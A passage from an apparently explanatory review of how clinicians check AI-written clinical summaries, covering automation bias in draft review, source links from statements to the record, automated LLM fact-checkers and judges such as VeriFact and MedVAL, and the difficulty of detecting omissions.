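Reviewers may miss errors because they have come to trust drafts that are mostly correct, but this explanation is the hardest to test. A clinician who looks up 20 statements and finds them all correct learns that checking rarely turns up an error, and may check less the next day. Researchers would need to follow the same clinicians for weeks or months to see whether their detection rates fell. The studies of missed errors described here were mostly short simulations, which can't show such a decline.

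The surgeons' comments suggest how reviewers might come to miss errors. One surgeon normally advised patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, but left a draft's advice of one week unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Another worried that the drafts could "manipulate our thinking". A surgeon who accepts the model's advice often enough may start to treat it as the standard and stop noticing where it differs from their own.

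Although surgeons missed some errors in the AI drafts, the drafts probably made their answers safer overall. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated answers written from scratch as harmful 14 times and directly edited drafts seven times.

### How well the studies represent practice

Researchers plant errors so that they know exactly what reviewers should find, but they also choose how obvious the errors are and how often they occur. Four of the 18 drafts in the messaging simulation were flawed, as were half of the faulty group's recommendations in the *NEJM AI* trial. If serious errors are much rarer in daily work, clinicians have less reason to stay alert and could catch a smaller share of them than in a study. Planted errors could also be subtler than the ones a model usually makes, in which case clinicians would catch a larger share in daily work. The paediatric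 trial avoids this problem because its errors came from the model itself.

Junior doctors write many discharge summaries, so the junior participants' detection rate is relevant to what hospitals send out. The rate may not apply to senior doctors, but experience does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors, since the primary care physicians missed many.

Participants in simulations work without the interruptions of a normal day and know that somebody will study their answers, which should make them more careful than usual. But they have no real patient to protect and no memory of the case. The finding that higher stakes didn't improve detection is particularly hard to apply to practice, because nobody could come to harm in the simulation.

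The paediatric trial is therefore the best guide to draft review among these studies, despite its size. It involved real patients and documents that doctors had to sign. But it took place in one department with one model, and children in an emergency department usually have shorter records than older patients on a hospital ward. Doctors may not remember a three-week stay in as much detail as a single short visit.

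### Training, warnings and forced checks

The *NEJM AI* trial shows that 20 hours of AI training is not enough to prevent automation bias. Ashoo writes that the training made no difference, but every physician in the trial had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have done worse. Researchers would have to randomise the training to find out.

General warnings that AI makes mistakes are unlikely to help much, since most clinicians already know this. Small recommends telling users which types of error a tool makes, which could be more useful. In the paediatric results, for example, doctors mostly missed errors in expanded abbreviations. A warning to check every expanded abbreviation would direct them to those errors, and they could act on it in seconds. Biro and colleagues also called for more research into which errors LLMs are likely to make and when. Hospitals would need to update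 such warnings whenever the model changed, and clinicians might still stop noticing them after a few weeks.

A forced check makes the clinician complete a step before signing. A ticked box, like a signature, is poor evidence that the clinician checked the summary. A better check would ask for information the clinician has to look up in the record, such as the current dose of a blood thinner. None of these studies tested a check like this, so its effect on the detection rate is unknown.

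The closest evidence comes from the surgeons who had to tell the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves. They revised 35% of the drafts, compared with 24% when they could edit directly, and other surgeons rated the resulting answers as significantly less harmful. But this method took 46 seconds per answer instead of 28, and it sometimes introduced new errors. The design of the editing screen can evidently change how much clinicians intervene.

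The time each check takes limits how many a hospital can require. Looking up six high-risk statements at 20 seconds each takes two minutes, which is more than the average time saving in the Stanford pilot's logs.

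## Links from each statement to its source

If each look-up takes five seconds, source links would cut the time to check six high-risk statements from two minutes to half a minute. But the links help only if they lead to the right evidence and the clinician opens them.

### How software makes a link

The most direct method is to have the LLM add a citation as it writes each statement. The citation can name a note or include a quote from it. With a quote, ordinary software can search the record for those exact words and reject the citation if they aren't there.

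In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 LLMs can link each statement to its source. They gave the models 222 invented clinical questions and the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to follow every clinical claim with an exact quote. Software checked that each quote appeared in the cited section, and a model judge decided whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for four of the models, as percentages of each model's claims.

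| Model | Has a matching quote | Quote supports at least part of the claim | Quote supports the whole claim | Whole claim supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most models quoted accurately but too little. In the earlier worked example, the words "Do not restart metformin" would support only part of the statement that the patient should wait for kidney tests in a week. The search for better quotes used the same guideline sections, so those sections already contained the evidence for most of Claude Opus 5's claims. But a clinician who opened one of its links would often have to search for the rest of the evidence, which is the work a link is supposed to save. Patient records are messier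 than guidelines, so the rates could differ for summaries.

Software can also add links after the model has finished the summary. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarise a medical note, split the summary into short claims and then match each claim to a passage in the note. Clinical informatics fellows checked 159 links from 10 notes and found 129 completely correct. Another 18 involved a slight change of meaning, such as "sore throat and cough" linked to "rhinopharyngitis", which doesn't always cause both. The other 12 were wrong, mostly because the claim was a hallucination.

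A link added after the summary is written leads to a passage that resembles the statement but may not be its source. An expert can check the links, but this is slow. The fellows typically took 10–25 minutes to check a 150-word summary and its links against a 300-word note and propose corrections.

A cheaper version of this method matches sentences without an LLM. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool that converts sentences into lists of numbers representing their meaning. The tool links each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the original note, and labels the match "verified" if the similarity score is at least 0.70 out of 1.

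Similar sentences can contradict each other. "Continue apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" differs from the correct instruction by one number, so the tool would probably class it as verified. The researchers chose the 0.70 cut-off after clinicians looked at sample matches, and did not formally validate it. The tool also shows only one source sentence, even if the summary sentence draws on several.

A third method starts with a fixed list of questions about the patient's condition. An LLM answers each question from the record, and the software tracks which note each answer came from. A model then writes the summary from these answers.

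### A heart-failure summary built from questions

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) used this method, which they call "extract-then-abstract", for patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. Experts listed what the admitting doctor needs to know, such as past heart procedures, diuretic use and ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat). The researchers call this kind of list a "summary bundle", and other diseases would need their own.

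GPT-4o searched each selected note for every item in the bundle. The software grouped the results by item, keeping the type and date of each note. GPT-4o then wrote the summary from the extracted information, pointed out where notes disagreed, and listed the source notes at the end.

With this method, the summary omits anything the list doesn't cover. A mistake in the extraction step can also reach the summary with a genuine reference attached, because the model that writes the summary doesn't have the original notes. The summary also depends on which notes are included. The researchers used recent discharge summaries, admission notes, outpatient notes and heart ultrasound reports, but left out emergency department notes and records from other health systems.

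Eight physicians tested the summaries by answering 19 questions about each of eight patients, alternating between the EHR alone and the EHR with a summary. They took an average of 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.46). Practice reduced the average time more, from 12.50 minutes for the first patient to 8.57 for the last.

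Accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it, also not a significant difference. The paper's abstract reports higher accuracy with the summaries, 88.0% against 86.4%, but those figures compare answers that physicians took from the summary with answers they looked up in the EHR, and they may have used the EHR for the harder questions.

Physicians finished faster when they answered more of the questions from the summary. The summary may have saved them time, but they may also have turned to the EHR more often for complicated patients.

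The references in the study were not clickable, so it was not a good test of links. To check a statement, a physician had to scroll to the bottom of the summary, find the note's type and date, and then open the note in the EHR. The physicians suggested showing the source when the reader hovers over a reference.

### Duke's trial of a cited search tool

Duke Health's Scout has more convenient links. A user types a request, and an LLM plans a search of the patient's notes, test results and uploaded documents. It then writes an answer in the format the user wants, with a citation for each claim. For claims based on notes, an "evidence card" shows the relevant passage.

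In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues compared Scout with the EHR alone. They recruited 20 clinical staff across seven specialties, half of them doctors and the rest nurses, physician assistants and others. In each specialty, a senior physician designed a realistic task, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists, and chose 10 patients' charts. Each participant completed five charts with Scout and five without, and the researchers randomised which came first. This produced 200 cases from 70 different charts. None of the participants already knew the patients.

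The typical time per case fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes with the EHR alone to 6.03 minutes with Scout. The time with Scout included writing requests and waiting for answers. The average workload score on the NASA Task Load Index fell from 32.8 to 24.1 out of 100.

The senior physicians scored the completed work without knowing whether the participant had used Scout. On a scale from 0 to 10, accuracy was 0.20 points higher with Scout (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61). Scout may not have improved accuracy, but it probably didn't reduce it by as much as half a point, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Completeness was 0.84 points higher, and relevance was almost unchanged.

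Participants felt they had performed slightly worse with Scout, but the evaluators did not agree. The researchers suggest that people may be more confident in information they have found themselves.

The trial is good evidence that a cited search tool can save time for staff who don't know the patient. It can't show how much of the saving came from the links, because Scout also did the searching and writing, and no group used it without citations. Participants answered specific queries, filled in set forms and synthesised the record, which is different from correcting a finished summary. In a separate pilot at Duke, about 54% of 6,641 requests were for summaries or general chart review, and nearly a third involved looking up particular information.

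### NYU Langone links every fact

Small and colleagues found false content in edited AI summaries, which raised concerns about automation bias at NYU Langone. The hospital then worked with Epic to link every fact in an AI draft to the original clinical note. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the hospital also planned to educate clinicians and give them decision support as they worked. Subramanian and Rosner call the links "a key feature" for clinicians facing the demands of real practice.

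Links could have helped the residents check doubtful facts within the study's short time limit, but the study can't show how many more errors the residents would have caught. NYU also planned a randomised trial that would give the summariser to only some clinicians, then compare the two groups' note quality and time spent. To measure the effect of the links alone, the hospital would have to give every clinician the drafts but only some of them the links.

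### Errors that links don't reveal

A source link starts from a statement in the summary, so it can't lead to information the summary leaves out. In the worked example, the reviewer could open every link and still not learn that the team had stopped metformin. Kahl and colleagues advise physicians to use summaries as a starting point when time is short, but not as a replacement for reading the chart.

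Kambhamettu and colleagues' tool partly addresses this by also linking the note back to the summary. Holding down a key highlights every passage in the note that has a matching claim in the summary. The summary may have left out the unhighlighted text, but the reader still has to decide whether any of it matters. Checking this is manageable for a 300-word note but much less so for the records of a long hospital stay. Kambhamettu and colleagues also warn that links could discourage people from reading the whole source.

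A statement can be wrong even when its citation is genuine. *Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model* uses the term "citation veneer" for answers that look well sourced but are incorrect or poorly supported. The Duke researchers manually checked 187 of Scout's claims about five patients and found errors in four claims. The main problems were symptoms listed in the wrong category and reliance on notes that newer ones contradicted. Two other claims were true but lacked a proper citation.

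When a claim links to an outdated note, the text of the note matches the claim, so the clinician has no reason to look for a newer note. Liu and colleagues added doubtful diagnoses to patients' notes, and links to these would likewise have made the diagnoses look better supported than they were.

Links work best when the linked passage clearly contradicts the summary. Kambhamettu and colleagues tested this with 20 members of the public, who answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors. In one example, a summary mentioned tests to monitor blood pressure, but the linked passage only described the patient's high blood pressure as stable. Participants answered 70% of the questions correctly with links and 12.5% without, and took an average of 1.8 minutes per question with links and 2.9 without.

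Participants were about equally confident with and without links, so those without them mostly didn't realise they had been misled. But the researchers had written questions about the parts of the summaries that were wrong, which hinted at which links to open. A clinician reviewing a draft with 30 links doesn't get that hint.

### How often clinicians open links

Ordinary users seem to open few links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which people using an AI search tool rarely clicked on sources. The paper warns that people may treat links as a sign of credibility and trust the answer more without checking it.

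The closest figure for clinicians comes from the heart-failure study, in which physicians answered 69.5% of the questions from the summary alone. The researchers asked them to record "EHR" as their source if they consulted it at all, even just to verify the summary, so the physicians checked the record for only about 30% of questions. They might have checked more often with clickable links.

They relied on the summary alone for 82.7% of answers about heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of answers about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest this is because it is easier to confirm something the summary mentions than to trust that the record contains nothing more.

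Clinicians who tried the click-to-inspect tool also checked selectively. The 46 participants, ranging from medical students to senior physicians, reviewed two invented patient charts and could open as many links as they liked. They rated the tool's usability at 86 out of 100 and said they wanted to check statements that were important or unexpected. Parambath and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately participants checked statements, or whether they caught errors. One co-author was from Abstractive Health, which sells medical summarisation software.

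Clinicians who checked only surprising statements would miss plausible errors such as the 2.5 mg apixaban dose. They would have a good chance of catching that error if they opened the link for every blood thinner.

AI scribes also link notes to their sources. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* explains that clinicians can highlight text in a note to see the matching part of the transcript and play the original audio. HIT Consultant reports that every organisation surveyed about Abridge's nursing product used the product's linked sources. But the survey covered only nine people at six organisations, and an organisation can use the feature even if its nurses seldom open a link.

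None of these sources reports how often clinicians open links in routine care. This matters because a reviewer who relies on links can't detect an error in the text of a summary without opening the link for the faulty statement. The detection rate for these errors is therefore *d* = *o* × *c*, where *o* is the share of faulty statements whose links the reviewer opens and *c* is the share of those statements they recognise as wrong. A reviewer who opens the links for 30% of faulty statements and recognises 90% of those as wrong will find 27% of the errors. Faster links will raise the detection rate only if they lead the reviewer to open more of them.

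Hospitals could measure link use by having the software record each click. These records would identify statements that clinicians didn't check through the links, but wouldn't prove that clinicians read the passages they opened. Hospitals could also compare the records with errors found in later audits to see whether clinicians had opened the links beside the incorrect statements.

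## Automated checks of what a summary says

An automated fact-checker compares every statement in a summary with the record and flags those that seem to lack support, whereas a source link exposes an error only if the clinician opens it. Most of the recent fact-checkers use an AI model to make the comparison. Findings differ widely on how far a hospital can trust these models.

### How VeriFact checks a statement

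Chung and colleagues built the fact-checker VeriFact at Stanford and tested it against their clinicians' labels. It runs on freely available models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

The software first cuts a summary into pieces of roughly 100 words or fewer, and Llama rewrites each piece as simple statements that make one claim each. It does the same to every note in the patient's record and stores the results, which the researchers call facts, in a database. (VeriFact can also work with whole sentences, which skips the rewriting.)

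For each statement in the summary, the software then searches the database for facts with similar meaning or wording. Another model ranks the matches by relevance, and the software sends up to 50 of them to the judge, along with the type of note each came from. The judge is Llama again, with different instructions. It labels the statement Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed and gives a reason. The software adds up the labels to produce a score sheet for the whole summary.

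In one example, an LLM had summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split the summary into 30 statements and labelled 27 Supported. One of the other three gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting the patient on a breathing tube, but according to the nursing notes, staff had done this for a procedure. VeriFact labelled the statement Not Supported and explained the discrepancy, so a clinician would know what to look for in the notes.

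VeriFact also applied the label Not Supported to the patient's history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, because the retrieved facts didn't mention it. By the researchers' definitions, the label should have been Not Addressed. VeriFact often confused the two labels. The difference matters because a clinician would correct a contradiction but might need to ask a colleague about something the notes don't mention.

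Twenty-five clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours producing the labels used to test VeriFact. Each of the 13,290 statements received three labels, so a label took about 2.4 minutes on average. At that speed, one clinician would need more than an hour to check the 28 claims in a typical LLM-written summary.

### What 92.7% agreement means

The researchers compared VeriFact's labels with the clinicians' final labels. For LLM-written summaries, the highest agreement was 92.7% for whole sentences and 88.8% for single claims. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports 93.2% for the version of the study published in *NEJM AI*.

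Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task because its 92.7% exceeds the clinicians' highest agreement with each other, 88.5%. But the first figure is for sentences and the second is for single claims. The clinicians' agreement on sentences was 84.7%, so VeriFact's lead there is larger than this comparison shows, and it has almost no lead on single claims.

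The comparison also sets VeriFact's agreement with a majority of clinicians against the agreement between individual clinicians. When three clinicians split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one clinician differs from the majority. Ignoring the few three-way splits, a clinician therefore disagrees with the majority half as often as with another clinician. The average clinician would then agree with the majority on about 94% of single claims and 92% of sentences.

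These estimates slightly favour the clinicians, because each clinician's own vote helped form the majority. VeriFact's figures are slightly high too, because the researchers tried 72 combinations of settings and used the same labels to pick the best. VeriFact is probably about as good as one clinician at labelling sentences, and may be worse with single claims.

Its accuracy depends heavily on the search. When the researchers gave the judge only five facts per sentence instead of 50, agreement fell from 92.7% to 72.8%. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most their hardware could handle.

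VeriFact did much worse on physicians' own summaries, with agreement of 66.8% for sentences and 64.9% for single claims. These summaries contained information missing from the notes, and VeriFact often chose the wrong one of the two negative labels. Merging those labels raised agreement to about 79%. A clinician who adds new information to an AI draft could cause the same problem, so it may be better to run the checker before the clinician edits.

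VeriFact cannot detect omissions, and it treats the record as true even when notes conflict. In another of the paper's examples, it labelled as Supported a statement that a patient became confused after taking the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone. The judge cited a nurse's note about the mix-up, but the retrieved facts also included a physician's note that the confusion was probably related to an infection.

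### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

An agreement figure combines two rates that a hospital needs to know separately. Sensitivity, or the detection rate, is the share of wrong statements that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of correct statements that it doesn't flag. A flag on a correct statement is a false alarm.

Suppose a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 statements, of which 20 are wrong.

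| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct statements | 98 | 882 | 980 |

The tool raises 114 flags, but only 16 of them (14%) point to real errors. False alarms outnumber real errors because there are so many more correct statements to flag by mistake. In general, the share of flags that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of statements that are wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 statements were wrong instead of 20, two-thirds of the same tool's flags would be right. This is one reason why a tool can do well in a test full of errors and then annoy clinicians on a ward. In CliniCIRCA, reviewers upheld only 15% of the judge's flags on the shorter summaries.

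The tool in the table agrees with the correct labels 89.8% of the time, but a tool that never flagged anything would agree 98% of the time and find no errors. Similarly, one of VeriFact's best configurations had 92.1% agreement on LLM-written sentences but labeled none of them Not Addressed, the label closest to a hallucination. The dataset probably contained few sentences that fit that label, so missing them all would have had little effect on overall agreement.

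Serious errors are even rarer. If two of the 20 wrong statements could seriously harm the patient, a tool that missed both but caught the other 18 would still have a sensitivity of 90%. That is higher than the sensitivity of the tool in the table, which might have caught both serious errors.

A hospital therefore needs to measure sensitivity for serious errors separately, which takes a lot of labelling. Even if a tool caught all of 30 serious errors, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 90%. At two serious errors per 1,000 statements, reviewers would have to label about 15,000 statements to find 30. That would take one clinician roughly 600 hours at the speed of VeriFact's labellers. Planting errors would take much less labelling, but the errors would be less realistic.

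### How MedVAL grades risk

Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, describe a method called MedVAL for training models to grade a whole text. The judge compares an LLM's output with the input it came from, lists the errors and assigns one of four risk levels:

| Level | Risk | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No expert review needed |
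| 2 | Low | Expert review optional |
| 3 | Moderate | Expert review required |
| 4 | High | An expert must rewrite the text |

Levels 1 and 2 count as safe, and levels 3 and 4 as unsafe. The judge checks for hallucinations, omissions, and wording that overstates or understates how certain or severe something is. It can detect omissions because it processes the entire input, which is practical for a short transcript but much harder for years of hospital records.

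The training needs no labels from physicians. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes two versions of each output, a clean one and one with deliberate errors at a randomly chosen level of severity. GPT-4o then grades both versions, and the researchers keep the pair if the grades are close to what they should be. Their measure of closeness is

*M* = 1 − [*a*² + (*b* − *δ*)² + (*b* − *a* − *δ*)²] / 6

where *δ* is the intended damage on a scale from 0 to 1, *a* is the grade for the clean version and *b* the grade for the damaged one. If GPT-4o grades both versions perfectly, *M* is 1. The researchers kept 1,131 of 2,000 examples, those with *M* of at least 0.9, and used them to train GPT-4o itself and several smaller models.

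The researchers tested the judges on 840 outputs that 12 physicians had graded. The outputs came from six tasks, including answering questions about medication, simplifying radiology reports and translating hospital summaries into Spanish. The task closest to writing a clinical summary, turning a doctor-patient conversation into an assessment and plan, accounted for 85 of the outputs. The researchers had prompted the writer model to add errors to about three-quarters of the 840.

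The table shows how well five models separated safe from unsafe outputs before and after the training.

| Model | Sensitivity before (%) | Sensitivity after (%) | Specificity before (%) | Specificity after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 79.2 | 86.1 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 78.4 | 84.8 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 78.8 | 65.1 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8 | 83.9 | 64.3 | 75.2 |
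| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.6 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 56.0 |

The smaller models improved most, which is useful for hospitals that want to keep patients' data on their own computers. The training made GPT-4o better at assigning the four risk levels, but the share of unsafe outputs it missed rose from 16.5% to 20.8%. Its overall accuracy hardly changed (84.6% before and 84.3% after).

Based on the published figures, we can calculate that about 55% of the test outputs were unsafe. At that rate, about 91% of the trained GPT-4o's flags would be right. If only 10% of a hospital's summaries were unsafe, there would be 100 unsafe summaries in every 1,000. The model would catch 79 of them, miss 21 and wrongly flag 85 safe summaries, so just under half of its flags would be right.

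### What "non-inferior to a single expert" means

Aali and colleagues also report that GPT-4o was statistically non-inferior to a single human expert. They tested this on 90 of the 840 outputs, 15 from each task, that more than one physician had graded.

For each output, the researchers took the majority grade as the correct answer and picked one physician's grade at random to represent a single expert. They then scored the model and the expert by F1, averaged over the four risk levels. For each level, F1 combines the share of outputs at that level that the grader identifies with the share of the grader's grades at that level that are correct. It runs from 0 to 1.

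The researchers had decided that GPT-4o could score up to 0.05 lower than the expert and still count as non-inferior. They resampled the 90 outputs 10,000 times to estimate how much chance could have affected the gap. With 95% confidence, GPT-4o's score was less than 0.05 below the expert's. If the expert scored 0.70, for example, the model's score would have to be above 0.65.

That is a much narrower claim than "as good as a doctor". The result covers 90 texts, many with planted errors, and only 15 were consultation notes. In two of the six tasks, only two physicians graded the texts, so there was no majority when they disagreed. F1 also gives all wrong grades equal weight, so grading a dangerous text as harmless counts no more than confusing levels 3 and 4. A model could therefore be non-inferior overall and still miss more dangerous texts than a physician would.

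### Scoring a summary in 22 seconds

Some judges score quality instead of looking for individual errors. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, had models fill in the PDSQI-9, the nine-part rating form that took physicians about 10 minutes per summary. They reused the summaries and physicians' scores from the form's original study, using 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing. Some authors worked for Epic, which sells summarisers.

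The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that works through a problem before answering. It received the patient's notes, the summary, the form and five scored examples. Each evaluation took 22 seconds on average and cost about five cents.

The model's scores agreed closely with the physicians'. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between the median of seven model runs and the median of the physicians' scores was 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement. Seven runs would cost about 35 cents, far less than a panel of physicians, and would take about two and a half minutes if done one after another.

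However, the ICC used measures consistency, so a judge that scored every summary one point too high could still have a perfect ICC. o3-mini usually gave the same score as the physicians or one point more. A lenient judge can still show which of two summarisers is better, but a hospital that used its scores to enforce a minimum would pass some summaries that physicians would fail.

The researchers also replaced one physician on the panel with o3-mini and found no significant change in the panel's reliability. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one unusual member has little effect on a panel of seven. Like a physician's score, the model's score doesn't show where the errors are.

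### Judges that missed hallucinations

*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026), a radiology study from Moscow, had much less encouraging results. It used the Russian-language records of 30 patients who had abdominal CT scans. Six LLMs summarised each record for the radiologist, producing 180 summaries. Groups of three radiologists agreed on ratings for each summary. Six LLM judges, one of which had also written some of the summaries, then rated them too.

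The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, where 1 is perfect. In their main set-up, the judges' agreement scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.76 for relevance and completeness, and from 0.37 to 0.55 for whether a summary contained hallucinations.

The low figures may be even worse than they look. When *W* compares only two sets of ratings, unrelated ratings score about 0.5 on average, not zero. If the researchers compared each judge with the radiologists' agreed ratings, the judges' answers about hallucinations had little or no connection with the radiologists'. (Yes-or-no answers produce many ties, which makes the exact baseline uncertain.)

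The paper's examples include both missed errors and false alarms. One summary added that a patient abused alcohol, which was not in the record, and the judge flagged no invented information. In another case, the judge wrongly marked a chest X-ray from 4 April 2025 as missing from the record. In a third, it rejected "non-small cell lung cancer" because the record's diagnosis code specified only a malignant lung tumour, but the record also listed squamous cell carcinoma, which is a type of non-small cell lung cancer. Judges also found some real errors, such as a cough and fever that the writer model had apparently made up from the patient's history of Covid-19.

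Borisov and colleagues advise against using model judges to detect hallucinations. Their evidence supports that advice for the judges they tested, which were fairly small models running on two consumer graphics cards. It is less clear whether it applies to larger models or to tools that check one statement at a time.

A larger study also found problems with bigger models. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six downloadable models on German clinical documents from University Hospital Essen. In one task, the models had to flag sections containing errors in letters to cancer patients. Depending on the model and instructions, they found 13% to 90% of the errors that experts considered major or critical. The lowest figure came from MedGemma, a Google model trained for medical use.

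The most sensitive judge, a 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, missed 10% of the major and critical errors (95% confidence interval 5–18%). It also raised so many false alarms that it had the lowest overall agreement with the experts of any judge in this task. A hospital that chose its judge by overall agreement would therefore have rejected the one that caught the most major and critical errors.

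### Why the results differ

| Study | What the judge did | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Labelled single statements against retrieved facts | Majority of three clinicians | 88.8–92.7% agreement |
| Aali and colleagues | Graded the risk of a whole text | Usually one physician | 79.2% sensitivity, 90.6% specificity (trained GPT-4o) |
| Croxford and colleagues | Scored nine qualities | Median of a panel of physicians | ICC of 0.818 |
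| Borisov and colleagues | Decided whether a summary contained hallucinations | Agreed rating of three radiologists | Kendall's *W* of 0.37–0.55 |
| Pakull and colleagues | Flagged sections with errors | Clinical experts | 13–90% of major and critical errors found |

The Moscow judges had a harder task than VeriFact's judge, which checks one statement against up to 50 relevant facts. They had to compare a whole summary with a record of 2,000–4,600 words and give a single answer, so one overlooked phrase could make the answer wrong. Language may also have contributed, since a version of Qwen3 with extra training on Russian text generally agreed with the radiologists better than the original did on quality ratings, though not on hallucinations.

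The proportion of errors in a test also affects its result. Most statements in the LLM-written summaries were correct, so VeriFact could reach high agreement by recognising those. MedVAL's test had so many unsafe texts that a judge had to recognise errors to do well, but this also makes the judge's flags look more reliable than they would be on a ward, where unsafe texts are rarer.

Disagreement among experts also limits how closely an automated judge can match them. The clinicians in the VeriFact study often disagreed about which statements were wrong, so some statements that VeriFact seemed to flag by mistake could be real errors that the majority overlooked.

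Small changes to a judge's instructions can change its answer. One of the Moscow judges gave the same summary 6 out of 7 for completeness on one scale and 4 out of 10 on another, while listing the same faults both times. In the German study, more detailed scoring rules made all the models' quality scores less accurate, although they helped most of the models find more errors. A hospital that changes a judge's instructions needs to test the judge again.

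None of these studies used the strongest models available in late 2026, which would probably miss fewer errors. Sensitivity would still need to be measured with a better judge, because the summariser will also improve and the remaining errors may be harder to find.

### Blind spots that the writer and the judge share

A judge model is most useful when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the summary. Suppose the summarizing model makes 100 errors and the judge normally catches 80% of them. If 30 come from a misreading that both models share, the judge will miss those 30 and about 14 of the other 70, so its sensitivity will be 56%.

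The model that writes a summary and the model that judges it are likely to share misunderstandings because LLMs learn from much of the same text. If the writer misreads an abbreviation such as "CP", a judge that reads the same note may make the same mistake and label the statement Supported. In the VeriFact study, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. It had different instructions for each job, but instructions can't supply missing knowledge.

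A model trained on another model's judgements can end up missing the same errors. MedVAL's training examples are labelled with GPT-4o's grades. If GPT-4o misses moderate or serious damage in a text, the formula usually removes that example. If it misses mild damage, the example can stay in the training set with the text labelled as fine. Either way, the new judge does not learn about the errors that GPT-4o missed.

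The evidence that language models used as judges favour their own writing is mixed. Croxford and colleagues found that GPT-4o's agreement with physicians didn't depend significantly on which model had written the summary. GPT-4o also rated its own summaries more harshly than the other judge in the comparison did.

Pakull and colleagues found a more general bias towards LLM-written text. When experts compared discharge summaries in pairs, they preferred the human-written one 84.6% of the time and the LLM-written one 7.4% of the time. The LLM judge that agreed most closely with the experts chose the LLM-written one 33.7% of the time. All six judges had this bias, and it was stronger in some models that had not written the summaries than in the one that had. The researchers think that judges favour features common to LLM writing, whichever model produced it. Using a judge from a different company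 may therefore not remove the bias.

Adding more judges doesn't always help either. Croxford and colleagues had several copies of o3-mini discuss their scores. In one case, two copies each gave a summary 5 out of 5 for organisation because its events were in date order, and the panel's final score was 5. A single copy working alone identified a wrong date for one event and gave the summary 3, which matched the physicians' median.

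Planted errors can't fully reveal shared blind spots, because a model that adds an error on purpose has represented it as an error. A better test uses mistakes that the hospital's own summariser made without being told to, and that clinicians found without seeing the judge's flags.

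## Finding what a summary leaves out

Checking each statement in a summary doesn't reveal what the summary omits. To find an omission, a reviewer has to read the source record, decide which facts the next clinician needs, and see whether the summary contains them. Omissions therefore take the longest to look for of any error, and they are also the most common.

### Why the search takes so long

Finding omissions takes longer when the record is longer, whereas the time needed to check statements depends mostly on the length of the summary. In *OmitEHR*, the notes from each hospital stay averaged about 580 sentences. The researchers measured how many of their tool's flags were right, but not how many omissions it missed, because they couldn't afford to have clinicians read whole records. In another study, described below, clinicians working without flags took 8.4 seconds per source sentence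 to read the source, highlight what was missing and edit the summary. At that speed, 580 sentences would take about 81 minutes.

A language model can read that much text quickly, but it is bad at noticing omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested model judges on pairs of visit notes that differed by one error. The judges scored each note separately against the transcript. When the error was something added or altered, the eight judges in the main test scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50–63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers think the judges miss omissions because asking whether anything is missing gives them no text to examine.

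Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive of the practical versions flagged 37% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete notes. Most of these results come from notes that the researchers edited to create omissions. They had to reset the same judge's threshold before it was usable on real notes from commercial scribes.

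Human reviewers may notice omissions as readily as factual errors. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught the two about equally often, according to Fox and colleagues. But those physicians were reviewing short replies to patients, which gave them much less to read than a hospital record. For a clinician checking a summary, the length of the record may be a bigger problem than the difficulty of noticing an omission.

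### Checking facts that a physician has named

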